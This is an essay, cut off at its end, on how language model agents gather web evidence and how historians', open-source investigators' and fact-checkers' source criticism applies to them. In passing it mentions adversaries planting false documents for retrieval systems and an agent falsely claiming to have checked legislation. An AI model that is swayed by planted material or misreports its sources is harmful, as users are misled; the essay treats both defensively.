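# Source criticism by language model agents when web evidence is stale or conflicting

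## How a language model agent gets evidence from the web

Source criticism means judging a source by its origin, its author's access to the facts, its independence and its date before relying on it. Historians do this with archives, and open-source investigators do it with photographs, videos and social media posts. Language model agents now have to do some of it too. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, and an agent is a language model that chooses its own searches, opens pages and writes an answer from them.

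Suppose a tenant asks an agent how large a deposit a landlord may take, and the agent finds four pages. The housing ministry's undated page gives a limit of two months' rent. A news report from last month gives one month's rent, and a blog post from 2017 gives three. An encyclopedia entry gives two months for most flats and three for furnished ones.

A careful person would settle this by checking the sources rather than counting them. They would ask whether the ministry has updated its page since the news report came out, whether the new limit is in force or has only passed parliament, where the blogger got the figure, and what source the encyclopedia's footnote cites. The agent needs the same facts, but whether it can get them depends a good deal on the software through which it reads the page.

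### Answering from fetched documents

A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. If parliament changes the deposit limit next year, the model will still have the old one. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls this temporal misalignment. One remedy it lists is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retrieval program fetches relevant documents from a database or the web when a question is asked, and the model answers with those documents in its input. Retrieval doesn't change the parameters, so they still contain the old limit even if a retrieved document gives the new one.

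The simplest form of RAG retrieves information only once, whereas an agent can retrieve more as needed. OpenAI's guide to web search for models such as GPT-6.2 Astra lists three actions: running a search, opening a page, and finding text within a page. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a similar loop for its Claude models. The model chooses when to search, and the company's servers run the search and return the results. This may happen many times before the model writes an answer with citations. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more.

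The agent may also answer without searching. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on something current or changing, and answers directly when it draws on established facts. A deposit limit could be treated as either. If the model treats it as settled law, it gives the tenant a figure from its training and has no source to criticise.

### From the query to the cited answer

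The agent first turns the question into a few search words, which leaves out some of the details. A question about the maximum rental deposit, for example, loses the tenant's country, whether the flat is furnished, and today's date. For some questions this does no harm. Anthropic gives the example of a search for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, and there is only one famous Claude Shannon. But a query for "maximum rental deposit" will match pages about many different limits.

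The search engine returns a ranked list of results, usually with a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract shown under the title) for each page. The rank is mostly an estimate of how well the page fits the query. A high rank doesn't guarantee accuracy, but a model may still rely on whatever comes first.

Google's *Control your snippets in search results* explains that Google creates snippets automatically, mostly from the page's own text, and picks the content that best relates to the particular search. The same page can therefore have different snippets for different searches. This helps people decide what to click, but anyone who reads only the snippet may miss important context. For example, a snippet may include a figure but omit the sentence that limits it to furnished flats. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in search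 results collected for a dataset. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles were about different things, such as separate divisions of the company and the release of its first cars.

Some tools return less than a snippet, and others return more. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a search returns only titles and addresses, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. Anthropic's general search tool returns the address, the title, the content and the date the site was last updated. It has no field for the author or publisher, though the address and title often identify the publisher. The date of the last update is the only date it gives, and for an encyclopedia entry that volunteers edit every week, that date has little to do with when someone wrote a particular sentence.

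To save space, newer versions of the same tool add a step in which the model writes a small program to filter the results. Only what passes the filter reaches the model's input. But a filter that looks for deposit amounts could easily remove a byline or the last review date at the top of the page.

**Opening a page.** A person who opens the ministry's page sees the crest, the grey banner that marks an archived page, the menu, the revision date in the footer and the neighbouring pages on the same subject before reading the main text. The agent receives text instead. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, in a version whose newest listed model is Claude Opus 4.8, returns the address, the title, the plain text of the page and a timestamp. The timestamp records when the tool fetched the page, not when someone wrote it, so an agent that confused the two would treat every page it fetched as new.

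The text itself may have gaps because the tool cannot handle pages that a browser has to assemble by running JavaScript, and it cuts off text beyond a length that the developer can set. The tool also keeps stored copies of pages to save time, so the text may not be the latest version. OpenAI's tool has a setting that restricts the agent to stored and indexed pages. If the ministry corrected its page this morning, the tenant could still get the old limit from a copy stored yesterday, even though its fetching time looks recent.

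Claude Code goes further and puts a second model between the page and the main model. The tool converts the page to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, and shortens it if it is long. A small, fast model then answers a prompt about the page, and for most fetches the main model sees only this answer. Anthropic calls this "lossy by design". If the prompt was "What is the maximum deposit?", the answer may be "Two months' rent", which is correct but omits the details needed to judge the source. The documentation warns that if the answer doesn't mention something, the prompt may simply not have asked about it. The agent can fetch the page again with a more specific prompt or download the raw page with another tool, but this helps only if it suspects that something is missing.

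Research systems often do their shortening by arithmetic. Cattan and colleagues first extracted the text of each page with a program called jusText, which strips out menus, headers and footers. They then cut the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with each window starting 256 tokens after the one before. An embedding model turned the query into a list of numbers, q, and each window into another list, w. The score of a window was the dot product of the two:

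score(w) = q · w = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + qₙwₙ

The researchers kept the windows with the highest scores, which were the closest in subject to the query. This is a sensible way to find the passage about deposits, but the score does not reflect who wrote the passage or when. A note at the bottom of a long page, such as "this guidance applies to leases signed before 2020", may therefore well be in a window they discarded.

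Historians and investigators look beyond a page to find out who runs the site and what else it has published. An agent can do this only by making further searches and fetches. For security, Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, either from the user or in earlier results. An agent therefore can't open a blogger's "About" page by guessing its address, and has to find a link or a search result first.

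Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. With Anthropic's search tool, each citation includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. That is about one sentence, which is enough to show the tenant the figure but seldom the conditions that apply to it.

The citations may also leave out pages the agent consulted. OpenAI's inline citations show only the most relevant references, while a separate "sources" field, which is often longer, lists every address the model consulted. If the agent opened the news report but cited only the ministry, the tenant sees an answer with an official link and no sign that a newer page contradicts it.

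The tool log, the software's record of the searches an agent ran and the pages it opened, can fill in part of this. Developers do not always have the full log, because Anthropic's tool has an option that omits search results from the response once the model's own code has processed them. Even a complete log leaves a gap. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that agent logs record queries, retrieved papers and executed code, but not which piece of evidence supports which claim.

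### Deep research systems

One model can do all of this alone, but for long reports developers usually divide the work. *SurveyWeave* (2026) describes deep research agents as systems that repeatedly plan searches, read sources and write a report based on what they find, citing the commercial products of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity as examples. Reports from these systems draw on dozens of web pages.

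An agent that reads dozens of pages has to work from notes because the full text takes up so much room. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. OpenAI caps the input for web search at 128,000 tokens, even for models that can take more, so one long paper would nearly fill it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) prints the instructions for one such agent. In each round, the model reviews a "memory" of the information so far and a plan of what remains. If something is missing, it updates the plan and searches again. Otherwise, it writes the report. If the agent doesn't record a page's publication date in the memory, it won't have the date when it writes the report unless it returns to the page.

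Other systems give each stage to a different model. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare the designs of Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, the two highest-ranked open-source systems on a leading test as of May 2026. Both have the same basic parts:

- a search engine, which retrieves the pages
- a searcher, which compresses them into summaries and extracts
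- a researcher, which writes notes with citations from the searcher's output
- an orchestrator, which assembles the final report

AI-Q adds a planner that writes the outline. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator writes the plan before any search, and a reporter then writes the report one chapter at a time.

MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its models, as the searcher, GPT-5 mini as the reporter, and the full GPT-5 as the orchestrator. This saves money because the searcher reads by far the most text. But it seems the wrong way round for source criticism, because the weakest model reads the page itself, including the date and byline, while the strongest works from the other models' accounts of it. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, in which errors can enter both the content and the citations as they are passed along.

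Some systems finish by having a model review the draft, but this may not help much when the writer's notes are missing evidence. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it can check whether the report agrees with the notes but cannot detect what the notes left out.

### Why the evidence conflicts

When the agent has its four pages in whatever form they arrived, it faces what researchers call a knowledge conflict. There are two kinds that matter for an agent on the web. In a context-memory conflict, to use the terms of Xu and colleagues, a document contradicts what the model learned in training: the model has three months from old training data, and the ministry's page has two. In an inter-context conflict the documents contradict each other. The vocabulary is not settled. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language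 Models* (2023) calls the first kind internal and the second external. (Xu and colleagues also describe a conflict within the model's memory, where the same model gives different answers to different wordings of one question.)

These names identify where a conflict occurs but not why, and the right answer depends on why. This is the main argument of Cattan and colleagues, who sorted disagreements between search results by cause and matched each cause with a suitable response. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) still uses their categories. Splitting one of these categories in two is useful for source criticism and gives five causes.

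Pages can seem to conflict because they use one name for different subjects. They then answer different questions and may all be right. For example, "CI" in police work can mean a confidential informant or a circle inspector. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) treats such ambiguity as a root cause of factual conflict, and cites earlier work that found more than half of the natural questions in one collection were ambiguous. A good test, from Cattan and colleagues, is whether one person could reasonably agree with all of the pages at once. If the blogger was writing about furnished flats, then the blog and the encyclopedia agree, and the right answer gives both limits and explains when each applies. A difference in precision, such as "April 1912" against "10 April 1912", is not a conflict.

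Pages can conflict because the facts have changed over time, even if each page was right when it was written. Cattan and colleagues found pages that put the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were published. The answer should follow the most recent information, and may mention that older figures are in circulation. But the newest page on deposit limits may describe a rule that does not apply yet, because a law can pass months before it takes effect.

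Some pages contain errors. One page in the dataset gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. The season began on 4 April and its last episode aired on 30 May, so the writer probably copied the end date instead of the start date.

Some pages are false because of **deception**, meaning that someone wanted to mislead readers. Cattan and colleagues group deception with error as "misinformation", and an agent answering a single question should disregard the false page in either case. The distinction matters for what the agent does next, because a careless writer's other pages may be fine, but a deceiver may have planted the same falsehood in several places so that the copies seem to confirm each other. Xu and colleagues describe adversaries who put false documents on the web for retrieval systems to find.

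Only five of the dataset's 458 queries involve misinformation of either sort, while 62 involve outdated information. The dataset's creators suspect that search engines already keep most misinformation out of the top ten results. They also chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each cause is on the web at large. With so few natural examples, researchers who want to study false pages mostly have to make their own.

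In a real dispute, the pages disagree because experts disagree, as they do about whether fasting helps people with diabetes. The agent's answer should then describe the positions without choosing between them. Legal rules can also be in dispute. If two courts have read the deposit law differently and no higher court has ruled, the tenant's question has no single correct figure yet, and an agent that gives one has made a mistake even if it accurately quotes a recent official page.

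## How historians and open-source investigators examine a source

An agent can't tell from the figures alone which of these causes produced a conflict. It has to find out where each page came from and how its author could know what it says. Historians have taught students to do this since the nineteenth century, and human rights investigators and professional fact-checkers have more recently developed methods for material on the web.

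### The historian's procedure

Langlois and Seignobos (1904) gave one of the best-known accounts of the historian's method in *Introduction to the Study of History*, first published in French in 1898. They start from the fact that a historian sees only a trace of an event, usually a text. Somebody saw or heard something, formed a belief about it, chose words and wrote them down, and any of these steps may have gone wrong. They compare the historian to a chemist who has to rely on a laboratory boy's account of the experiments. An agent reading web pages similarly relies on other people's accounts of events it did not observe.

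Historians divide source criticism into two parts. **External criticism** examines whether the text is intact, who wrote it, and when and where it was written. **Internal criticism** examines what the author meant, whether the author believed it, and whether the author was in a position to know.

External criticism begins with the text because the original of an old document has usually disappeared, leaving only copies of copies. Scribes skipped lines, misread letters and "corrected" words they didn't understand. Later writers also inserted sentences (interpolations) or extended a chronicle without marking where the first author stopped (continuations). Web pages have the same problem. An editor may change one figure in an old post and nothing else, and a volunteer-edited encyclopedia entry consists almost entirely of interpolations and continuations.

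Historians next try to establish who wrote the document, where and when. Langlois and Seignobos hold that a document is useless if all three are unknown, but they treat a name on the cover as no more than a presumption. They cite the forger Vrain-Lucas, who offered the collector Chasles signed letters from Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene. Historians therefore check a claimed author against the handwriting, the language, the standard phrases of official documents and the events that the text mentions. Saint Bonaventura, who was born in 1221, can't have written a poem that survives in eleventh-century handwriting. Historians also look for traces of the document elsewhere. A medieval charter is probably a fake if nobody quoted it before the seventeenth century and the only scholar who had seen it was a known fraud.

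Langlois and Seignobos thought extreme distrust almost as harmful as extreme credulity, and they ridiculed Father Hardouin, who believed that medieval monks had written the works of Vergil and Horace. An agent that refused to believe any page about deposits would help the tenant no more than one that believed them all.

Internal criticism starts with establishing what the text means. The Latin word *suffragium* meant a vote in classical times and help in the Middle Ages, so a historian has to know how people used a word in the author's time and country. The word "deposit" can cause similar trouble if one page counts prepaid last month's rent as part of it and another doesn't. Langlois and Seignobos also insist on a "rule of context", which requires reading the whole text before using a phrase from it. An agent that quotes a figure from a search snippet breaks this rule.

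The historian asks the remaining questions, about good faith and accuracy, of each statement separately. Langlois and Seignobos warn against sorting authors into good and bad and then believing everything the good ones wrote. Even a simple record of a sale states the date, the place, the buyer, the seller and the price, and the clerk may have got one wrong and the rest right. They also warn against being too impressed by an authentic document, since authenticity shows only where it came from. If the housing ministry's page is authentic, then the ministry published it, but the limit stated there may still be wrong.

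They list six situations in which authors tend to be insincere and four in which they tend to be mistaken. Suppose that the tenant's 2017 blog post comes from the website of a letting agency. According to the post, the limit is three months' rent, the agency's tenants are happy to pay it, and fewer than one in a hundred of its tenancies end in a dispute. The ten questions apply like this:

| Concern | Question about the author | The letting agency's post |
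|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Did the author stand to gain if readers believed the statement? | The agency works for landlords, and a tenant who believes in a high limit will pay more without arguing. |
| Good faith | Did a rule or custom push the author into an untrue statement? | Company policy may require a new "last reviewed" date every year, so a clerk may add one without rereading the post. |
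| Good faith | Did the author favour or dislike some group? | The writer may see disputes through landlords' eyes. |
| Good faith | Was the author vain about themselves or their group? | A low dispute rate makes the agency look good. |
| Good faith | Did the author want to please the public, or avoid shocking it? | Landlords who read the post would like to hear that tenants don't mind paying. |
| Good faith | Did the author improve the story for literary effect? | The post may open with a tenant whose damage came to exactly three months' rent. |
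| Accuracy | Did prejudice, illusion or a leading question distort the observation? | Staff may have asked tenants whether they were happy just as they were about to sign the lease. |
| Accuracy | Was the author badly placed to observe, or writing long afterwards? | The agency hears from tenants who complain, and seldom from those who give up and move out. |
| Accuracy | Could the author have checked, but didn't bother? | The writer may have taken the limit from an older post instead of opening the law. |
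| Accuracy | Is this something that nobody could learn by observation alone? | "Fewer than one in a hundred" is a total, so someone had to count, and to decide what counted as a dispute. |

The three statements differ in reliability. The one about happy tenants is very weak evidence. The dispute rate may be right, but it makes the agency look good and readers can't check it.

The legal limit is more credible because it meets some of the conditions Langlois and Seignobos give for believing a statement. Authors rarely lie when the lie would damage their own purpose, when readers could easily catch it, or when they don't care about the matter. They are rarely mistaken about large, lasting facts that many people can observe. A statement that contradicts the author's expectations is also more likely to be true, since the author had no reason to imagine it. Any landlord could look up the limit,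 and one who got into trouble by relying on a false figure would blame the agency. So the figure was probably right in 2017, at least for some flats, but this doesn't show that it is still right.

Criticism of a single document can show at most that a statement is probably true. According to Langlois and Seignobos, its only certain results are negative, such as when a historian rejects a statement because its author could not have had any information about the matter.

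They also recommended taking notes on separate slips of paper, each with an exact reference to its source, so that historians could rearrange their notes without forgetting where each one came from. A research agent that works from a running memory of what it has read likewise needs to keep its notes separate and record the exact source of each.

### Open-source investigation

Open-source investigators work with information that the public can lawfully get, such as social media posts, videos and satellite images. Their method is young. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) criticizes most handbooks on open-source intelligence (OSINT) for teaching tools, and says that methodology has only recently been written up in documents such as OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). OHCHR, the United Nations human rights office, developed the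 Protocol with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the final version came out under OHCHR's name in 2022.

The Protocol is for investigations of war crimes and human rights abuses, which may end in court, where the other side can challenge every step. It divides an investigation into six phases: searching, a first assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators repeat this cycle many times because their findings often give them something new to search for.

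Suppose a photograph on social media shows a notice on the housing ministry's door that cuts the deposit limit to one month's rent. An investigator following the Protocol would first write down the question, what is already known and what is only assumed. They would use several search engines, because each gives different results, and log the search terms and engine that led to each useful item. They wouldn't need to log every result, which OHCHR considers too much work for too little value.

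The investigator would then decide whether the photograph is relevant, whether it looks reliable at first sight and whether it is likely to disappear. If it might disappear, they would save the best copy they have and look for a better one later. The Engine Room's *The Responsible Open Source Investigations Workbook* (2022), a guide for human rights researchers, also puts preservation ahead of verification.

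A screenshot may be enough for internal notes. Evidence for court requires at least the web address, the page's HTML source code and an image of the full page with the date and time. Ideally the investigator also saves the comments, any data embedded in the file, and a record of who collected it and when. They add a hash value, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. If the same program gives the same string later, the file is almost certainly unchanged. The investigator stores the hashed copy securely and works on another.

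**Verification** covers the source, the file and the content. The investigator tries to trace the photograph back to its first upload, but OHCHR prefers the term "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted an earlier copy or shared it in a private chat. The investigator then checks whether the uploader's other posts suggest that they live in the capital, where the ministry is, whether they belong to a tenants' group or a landlords' association, and who pays them. An account with years of ordinary local posts is more convincing than one that appeared last week.

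The file may contain metadata, such as when the camera took the picture. Social media platforms often strip or replace metadata when they convert an upload, so its absence proves little. The investigator can still establish the location by comparing the door and the buildings around it with maps and satellite images, a method OHCHR calls geolocation. Shadow lengths help establish the time of day, and weather records can help test the date. Journalists use similar checks in war reporting. PITG describes comparing weapons in footage with a public database of munitions, and following aircraft and ships on tracking sites.

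Finally, the investigator reports their methods, sources and gaps, including any evidence against their conclusion. If they couldn't find out who uploaded the photograph, they should say so.

The tenant's agent doesn't need most of this, including the hash values, to answer a question about deposits. But the log and the record of gaps would help anyone who wants to check its answer, and software can produce both with almost no extra work.

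### Lateral reading

Most people deciding whether to trust a website have only a few minutes. Professional fact-checkers use a quick method called lateral reading. They look briefly at the page, then leave it and open new tabs to see what other sites say about the organisation behind it.

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford University undergraduates as they evaluated live websites and searched for information on social and political issues. The historians and students were often misled by features that a site's owner can easily manipulate, such as an official look.

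One of the websites belonged to the American College of Pediatricians. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, a review of Wineburg's later book on the subject, reports that many of the historians judged sites by features such as fonts and footnotes, which led some to pick the College as the more reputable of two organisations. The fact-checkers immediately opened other sites. A review of the same book on the history website Bunk says they found that the College was a splinter group of doctors who opposed adoption by same-sex couples, and that critics had accused it of distorting published research.

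It is odd that historians did badly at this, since Langlois and Seignobos tell them to establish the author's identity among the first things they do. Langlois and Seignobos also recommended something close to lateral reading, which was to collect what other documents say about a text and its author. According to MiddleWeb, Wineburg's explanation is that historians are used to scholarly publishing, where several safeguards keep citations reliable. An unfamiliar website has none of these safeguards. The historians presumably knew the right questions but didn't think to ask them.

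Readers who leave a page to check it also need to search well. Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students read laterally but failed to put quotation marks around an exact phrase when searching for it. Digital Promise, an education non-profit, reports that the fact-checkers took longer than the others to look through the search results before choosing one, a habit known as "click restraint" that an agent lacks if it opens the top three results by default.

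The American College of Pediatricians (2023) objects to the study, arguing that the two groups who scrutinised the texts reached very different conclusions from the one group that ignored them and looked for opinions on the internet. It also accuses Wineburg and McGrew of bias and points out that their 2017 working paper had not been peer reviewed. That is correct, but the College does not mention the version they published in the journal *Teachers College Record*, *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (McGrew and Wineburg, 2019). The College's obvious interest in the matter is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

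The complaint about opinions has more merit. Lateral reading reveals a publisher's reputation, which can be wrong. It also can't settle whether a particular statement is true, because a partisan group may quote a study accurately and a respected one may misquote it. But a reader who wants to know what kind of organisation runs a website will learn more from outsiders than from the site's design. The study's size is a better reason for caution. Its sample of ten historians and ten fact-checkers is enough to show that the two groups can work very differently, but too small to measure how large the difference is in general.

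### What each method takes for granted

The three methods ask similar questions under different conditions, and it isn't obvious which conditions are closest to an agent's.

Langlois and Seignobos could assume plenty of time. They mention critical editions of medieval romances that took several years of comparing manuscripts, which remained available throughout. Online videos may disappear within hours, so open-source investigators save them before checking them. Fact-checkers work in minutes and save time by relying on what others have already found out about a publisher. An agent that makes between one and a dozen searches is closest to the fact-checker, although it can read much faster.

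Historians, open-source investigators and lateral readers also differ in their access to originals. A historian often has only copies and can't question an author who died centuries ago. An investigator often has a version that a platform has converted, but can watch what the uploader posts next and may find a better copy. Lateral readers often don't need the original, because they are asking about the publisher. An agent has better access than any of them when the original is a public document. It may be able to fetch the text of the deposit law in one step, and the main risk is that it answers from the news report without trying to open the law itself.

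Langlois and Seignobos knew of many forgers, but someone who faked a charter in the seventeenth century can't adapt to a new test. Most of the falsehoods they list come from vanity, custom and carelessness, and few of the people responsible were thinking of future historians. People who plant false material online, by contrast, may know exactly how investigators work. OHCHR therefore suggests reviewing an account's posting history, partly to catch deliberate deception. Lateral reading is good at exposing a site made to look more credible than it is, but it depends on the other sites being honest, so someone who controls several of them can defeat it.

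This last weakness matters for agents because some people plant documents specifically for retrieval systems to find. A tool that returns plain text gives agents one accidental advantage over the historians at Stanford because it removes the fonts and the logo, but it leaves the footnotes and the official-sounding name.

### Whether historians agree on the rules

One possible objection to borrowing historians' methods is that historians have no agreed standard. The historian David Hackett Fischer wrote in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970) that they tend to agree in principle but not in practice, and that no specific canons of proof are generally accepted or widely observed. Seventy years earlier, Langlois and Seignobos similarly complained that most of their colleagues only asked whether an author was roughly "trustworthy".

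A seven-step summary of source criticism now circulates under the names of Langlois, Seignobos and the German historian Ernst Bernheim, but Langlois and Seignobos argued against two of its steps. Under the first step, historians consider an event proved if all the sources agree. Under a later one, they can trust a whole source once outside authorities have confirmed parts of it. Langlois and Seignobos wanted historians to find out whether agreeing sources were independent before drawing any conclusion, and to judge every statement separately.

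Historians disagree much more about how much evidence is enough than about which questions to ask of a source. Nearly all would agree that it matters whether an author was present, had something to gain, or wrote forty years after the event. The Berkeley Protocol, which drew on more than 150 consultations with lawyers, technologists, journalists and others, covers many of the same questions: who the source is, what the source's interests are, how soon after the event they wrote, and whether the account is consistent with itself and with outside facts.

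That is enough to judge how an agent works. An evaluator can see without a theory of historical proof that an agent chose a page because it came first in the results, or that it never looked for a date. The objection does matter when the evidence is close. If two pages each have something in their favour, competent historians could reasonably prefer different ones, so an evaluator shouldn't mark either choice as a mistake.

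### Four tests of an agent's practice

An agent trained on Langlois and Seignobos can probably recite their rules on request. To judge whether it follows them, we can look for four things in its behavior.

An agent should prefer one source to another because of the author's access to the facts, interests and independence, and the source's date, not because of a high search rank, a long list of footnotes or a confident tone. Langlois and Seignobos warned that an "accent of sincerity" and a wealth of precise detail impress readers without showing that anything is true. An evaluator can test this by giving the agent two versions of a page that differ in one respect. If the publisher changes from a ministry to a letting agency, the agent should trust the page less about what the law is. If only the number of footnotes changes, and the footnotes support nothing that matters to the question, its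 trust should not change.

An agent should check its sources without being prompted. If the user writes "check who published each page", a good result shows that the agent can check, but not that it would have done so without the instruction. The historians at Stanford are a reminder that the ability to check can be very different from the habit of checking. The evaluator should therefore ask the same questions with and without the reminder and compare the results. Some of the questions should turn up only one page, with nothing to contradict it. Langlois and Seignobos thought that historians must begin by doubting a document, whereas most people start to doubt only when two documents disagree.

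**The agent searches further when sources conflict.** When the ministry's page gives two months and the news report gives one, the agent should look for the law itself or the date the new limit takes effect. Choosing the more official page or telling the tenant that the limit is "one to two months" would be quicker, but neither would explain why the pages differ. The tool log shows whether the agent searched again and what for. The evaluator also needs a comparison case in which the pages agree, because otherwise an agent that makes ten searches for every question would pass without having noticed the conflict.

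**It reports truthfully what it consulted.** If the agent tells the tenant that it checked the legislation, the tool log should show that it opened the legislation. Someone reading the log can catch a false claim, but can't prove from it that a page the agent opened influenced the answer. The agent should also report failed attempts. If it tried to open the legislation and got an error, the tenant needs to know, because they may be able to open it themselves.

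## Primary and derivative sources

An agent can answer the tenant's question without opening the deposit law, because each of the four pages it found gives a figure. For a given question, the **primary source** is the record or witness closest to the fact, with no surviving account in between. A **derivative source** takes its statement from another source. If the question is what limit the law sets, the law is the primary source and all four pages are derivative.

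Whether a source is primary or derivative depends on the question. If the tenant wanted to know what the letting agency was telling landlords in 2017, the agency's blog post would be the primary source and the law would not help. A book review is primary for the reviewer's opinion and derivative for the contents of the book. It also depends on which sources survive. When a chronicler quotes a letter that is later lost, the chronicle is the closest historians can get to the letter, so they treat the chronicle as primary until somebody finds the letter.

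A primary source is close to the fact it reports, but people often use "primary" as praise, as if it also meant reputable or true. A newspaper with an excellent record is still a derivative source for the deposit law. A stranger's photograph of the notice on the ministry's door may be primary for the notice's wording. Even the self-interested letting agency is the primary source for its own dispute rate, since nobody else counted the disputes. Using a primary source avoids errors introduced in retelling, but the historian's questions about good faith and accuracy still apply.

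### Hard cases

Suppose a landlords' association claims in a press release that the average deposit has fallen by 10%. The press release is the primary source for what the association announced. It is weak evidence that deposits fell, because the association has an interest in the matter and the figure must come from somewhere else, perhaps a survey of its members. An agent can properly cite the press release for "the association says deposits have fallen by 10%", but if it leaves out "the association says", it is making a claim about deposits themselves, and the original source of the figure would be closer evidence for that.

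Court rulings often come with a summary written by a clerk or publisher. US Supreme Court summaries carry a notice that they are not part of the court's opinion. A summary is useful for finding the right case, but one that gives the outcome in a single sentence may drop a condition that the judges attached to it. The ruling itself is a primary source only for some questions. In a dispute over a tenant's deposit, it is primary for how the court read the deposit law but derivative for whether the tenant broke a window, since the judge learned that from witnesses.

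A news report of a study can be accurate in its main figures but unreliable in its details. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on the day's news. A newsletter article about the study, *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, gives the same accuracy figures as the paper. But it names Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro as the models that sorted the chatbots' errors by cause. In the paper, those three graded free-text answers, while GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro sorted the errors. The article also reports that the chatbots did worse in languages other than English, "especially Hindi". The paper puts French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish within 2.4 percentage points of English and presents Hindi as the exception. The journalist may have worked from another version of the paper. These differences would matter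 little to most readers, but anyone judging how well the errors were sorted would look up the wrong models.

A dataset is usually closer to the original evidence than a chart made from it, because whoever drew the chart chose which rows to include and how to group them. Reading a value off the chart by eye adds further error. But statistics offices revise their datasets, so if the question is what an office reported last year, an old chart may preserve a figure that the current dataset no longer contains.

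### Ranke on Guicciardini

Leopold von Ranke's critique of Francesco Guicciardini is historians' model case of demoting a respected source. Guicciardini was a Florentine statesman who served the popes as a governor and helped command their army during the wars he later described in his *History of Italy*. Readers had trusted the book since the sixteenth century, largely because he had been so close to events. In 1824 Ranke, a German historian, made Guicciardini the main target of *Zur Kritik neuerer Geschichtschreiber*, a critique of early modern historians published as a companion to his own first book.

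Ranke looked for Guicciardini's sources by comparing the text with earlier histories. He found that Guicciardini had taken a good deal from them, including from Galeazzo Capella's account of the wars over Milan, even for a period when Guicciardini himself held high office. Ranke also checked Guicciardini's descriptions of treaties against the treaties themselves, and the speeches against other evidence of what the speakers had said. He concluded that Guicciardini had got some of the treaty terms wrong and made up many of the speeches. Historians who had cited the book as a participant's testimony were often citing Capella without knowing it.

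Later historians thought Ranke too severe, because Guicciardini's family papers showed that he had also worked from official Florentine documents. Even so, an eyewitness can repeat what others wrote, so whether a source is primary depends on the particular statement. Similarly, the ministry may well have drafted the law, but the clerk who wrote its page on deposits could have copied the figure from an old leaflet.

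### The argument for going to the original

The usual argument for preferring primary sources has three premises: each retelling can add an error, the original is available, and the reader can interpret it.

Errors accumulate as writers repeat one another. If each writer passes on a detail correctly 95% of the time and nobody corrects anyone else, the detail has a 0.95⁴, or about 81%, chance of surviving four retellings. Even experts make such errors. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) rechecked a 2006 review of measurements of how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle. They gave 18 of the original papers to seven language models. In several places, almost all the models' values differed from the review's, and the review turned out to be wrong. It had used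 a wrong conversion factor, attached magnesium concentrations to the wrong measurements, and given 25 °C where a paper had only "room temperature". Niederer was the first author of the 2006 review, so he had no obvious interest in finding fault with it.

Retelling can also remove errors. A reporter who calls the ministry may learn that its page has a misprint, and a recent review may warn that a paper has been withdrawn, which an old copy of the paper won't show. The 81% figure holds only if none of this happens. A derivative source can therefore be more accurate than its original, though an agent needs some sign that the writer checked, such as a correction or a quoted reply from the ministry.

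Agents often can't reach the primary source on the web. Papers sit behind paywalls, and some publishers block the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages. The BBC does this and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore the block. Suzgun and colleagues wrote all their questions from BBC articles, yet GPT-5 cited the BBC in only 0.2% of its answers, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never did. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%, which may have more to do with looser compliance with such blocks than with better search. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so other outlets usually had the same facts. Marking it down for not citing the BBC would penalise it for complying with the BBC's block.

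The third premise is the weakest for specialised documents. In the study by Romanov and colleagues, the models reported the binding values correctly in at least 99% of cases, but identified which preparation of the protein a value belonged to in only 80.7%. The papers date back to the 1980s and use terms that have since changed. The software that read two scanned papers also garbled the exponents. On one paper from 1987, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%. Attaching a correct number to the wrong preparation is a particularly bad error, because anyone who checks the citation will find the number on the page.

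Laws can be just as hard to use directly. In housing law, one section may define "deposit", another may set the limit, and a schedule at the end may exempt furnished flats, while an amending act may contain little more than an instruction to replace "two" with "one". An agent that would otherwise quote a single section is safer using a guide by housing lawyers. If a patient asks whether a drug works, a careful review of twenty trials is a better source than any one of them, even though each trial is the primary source for its own result.

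This objection should weaken as models improve. With an expert's detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of all the details in the heart-muscle papers right, and DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V3.2.

### A rule for agents

The objections leave the preference for primary sources standing as a default. An agent could apply it in six steps:

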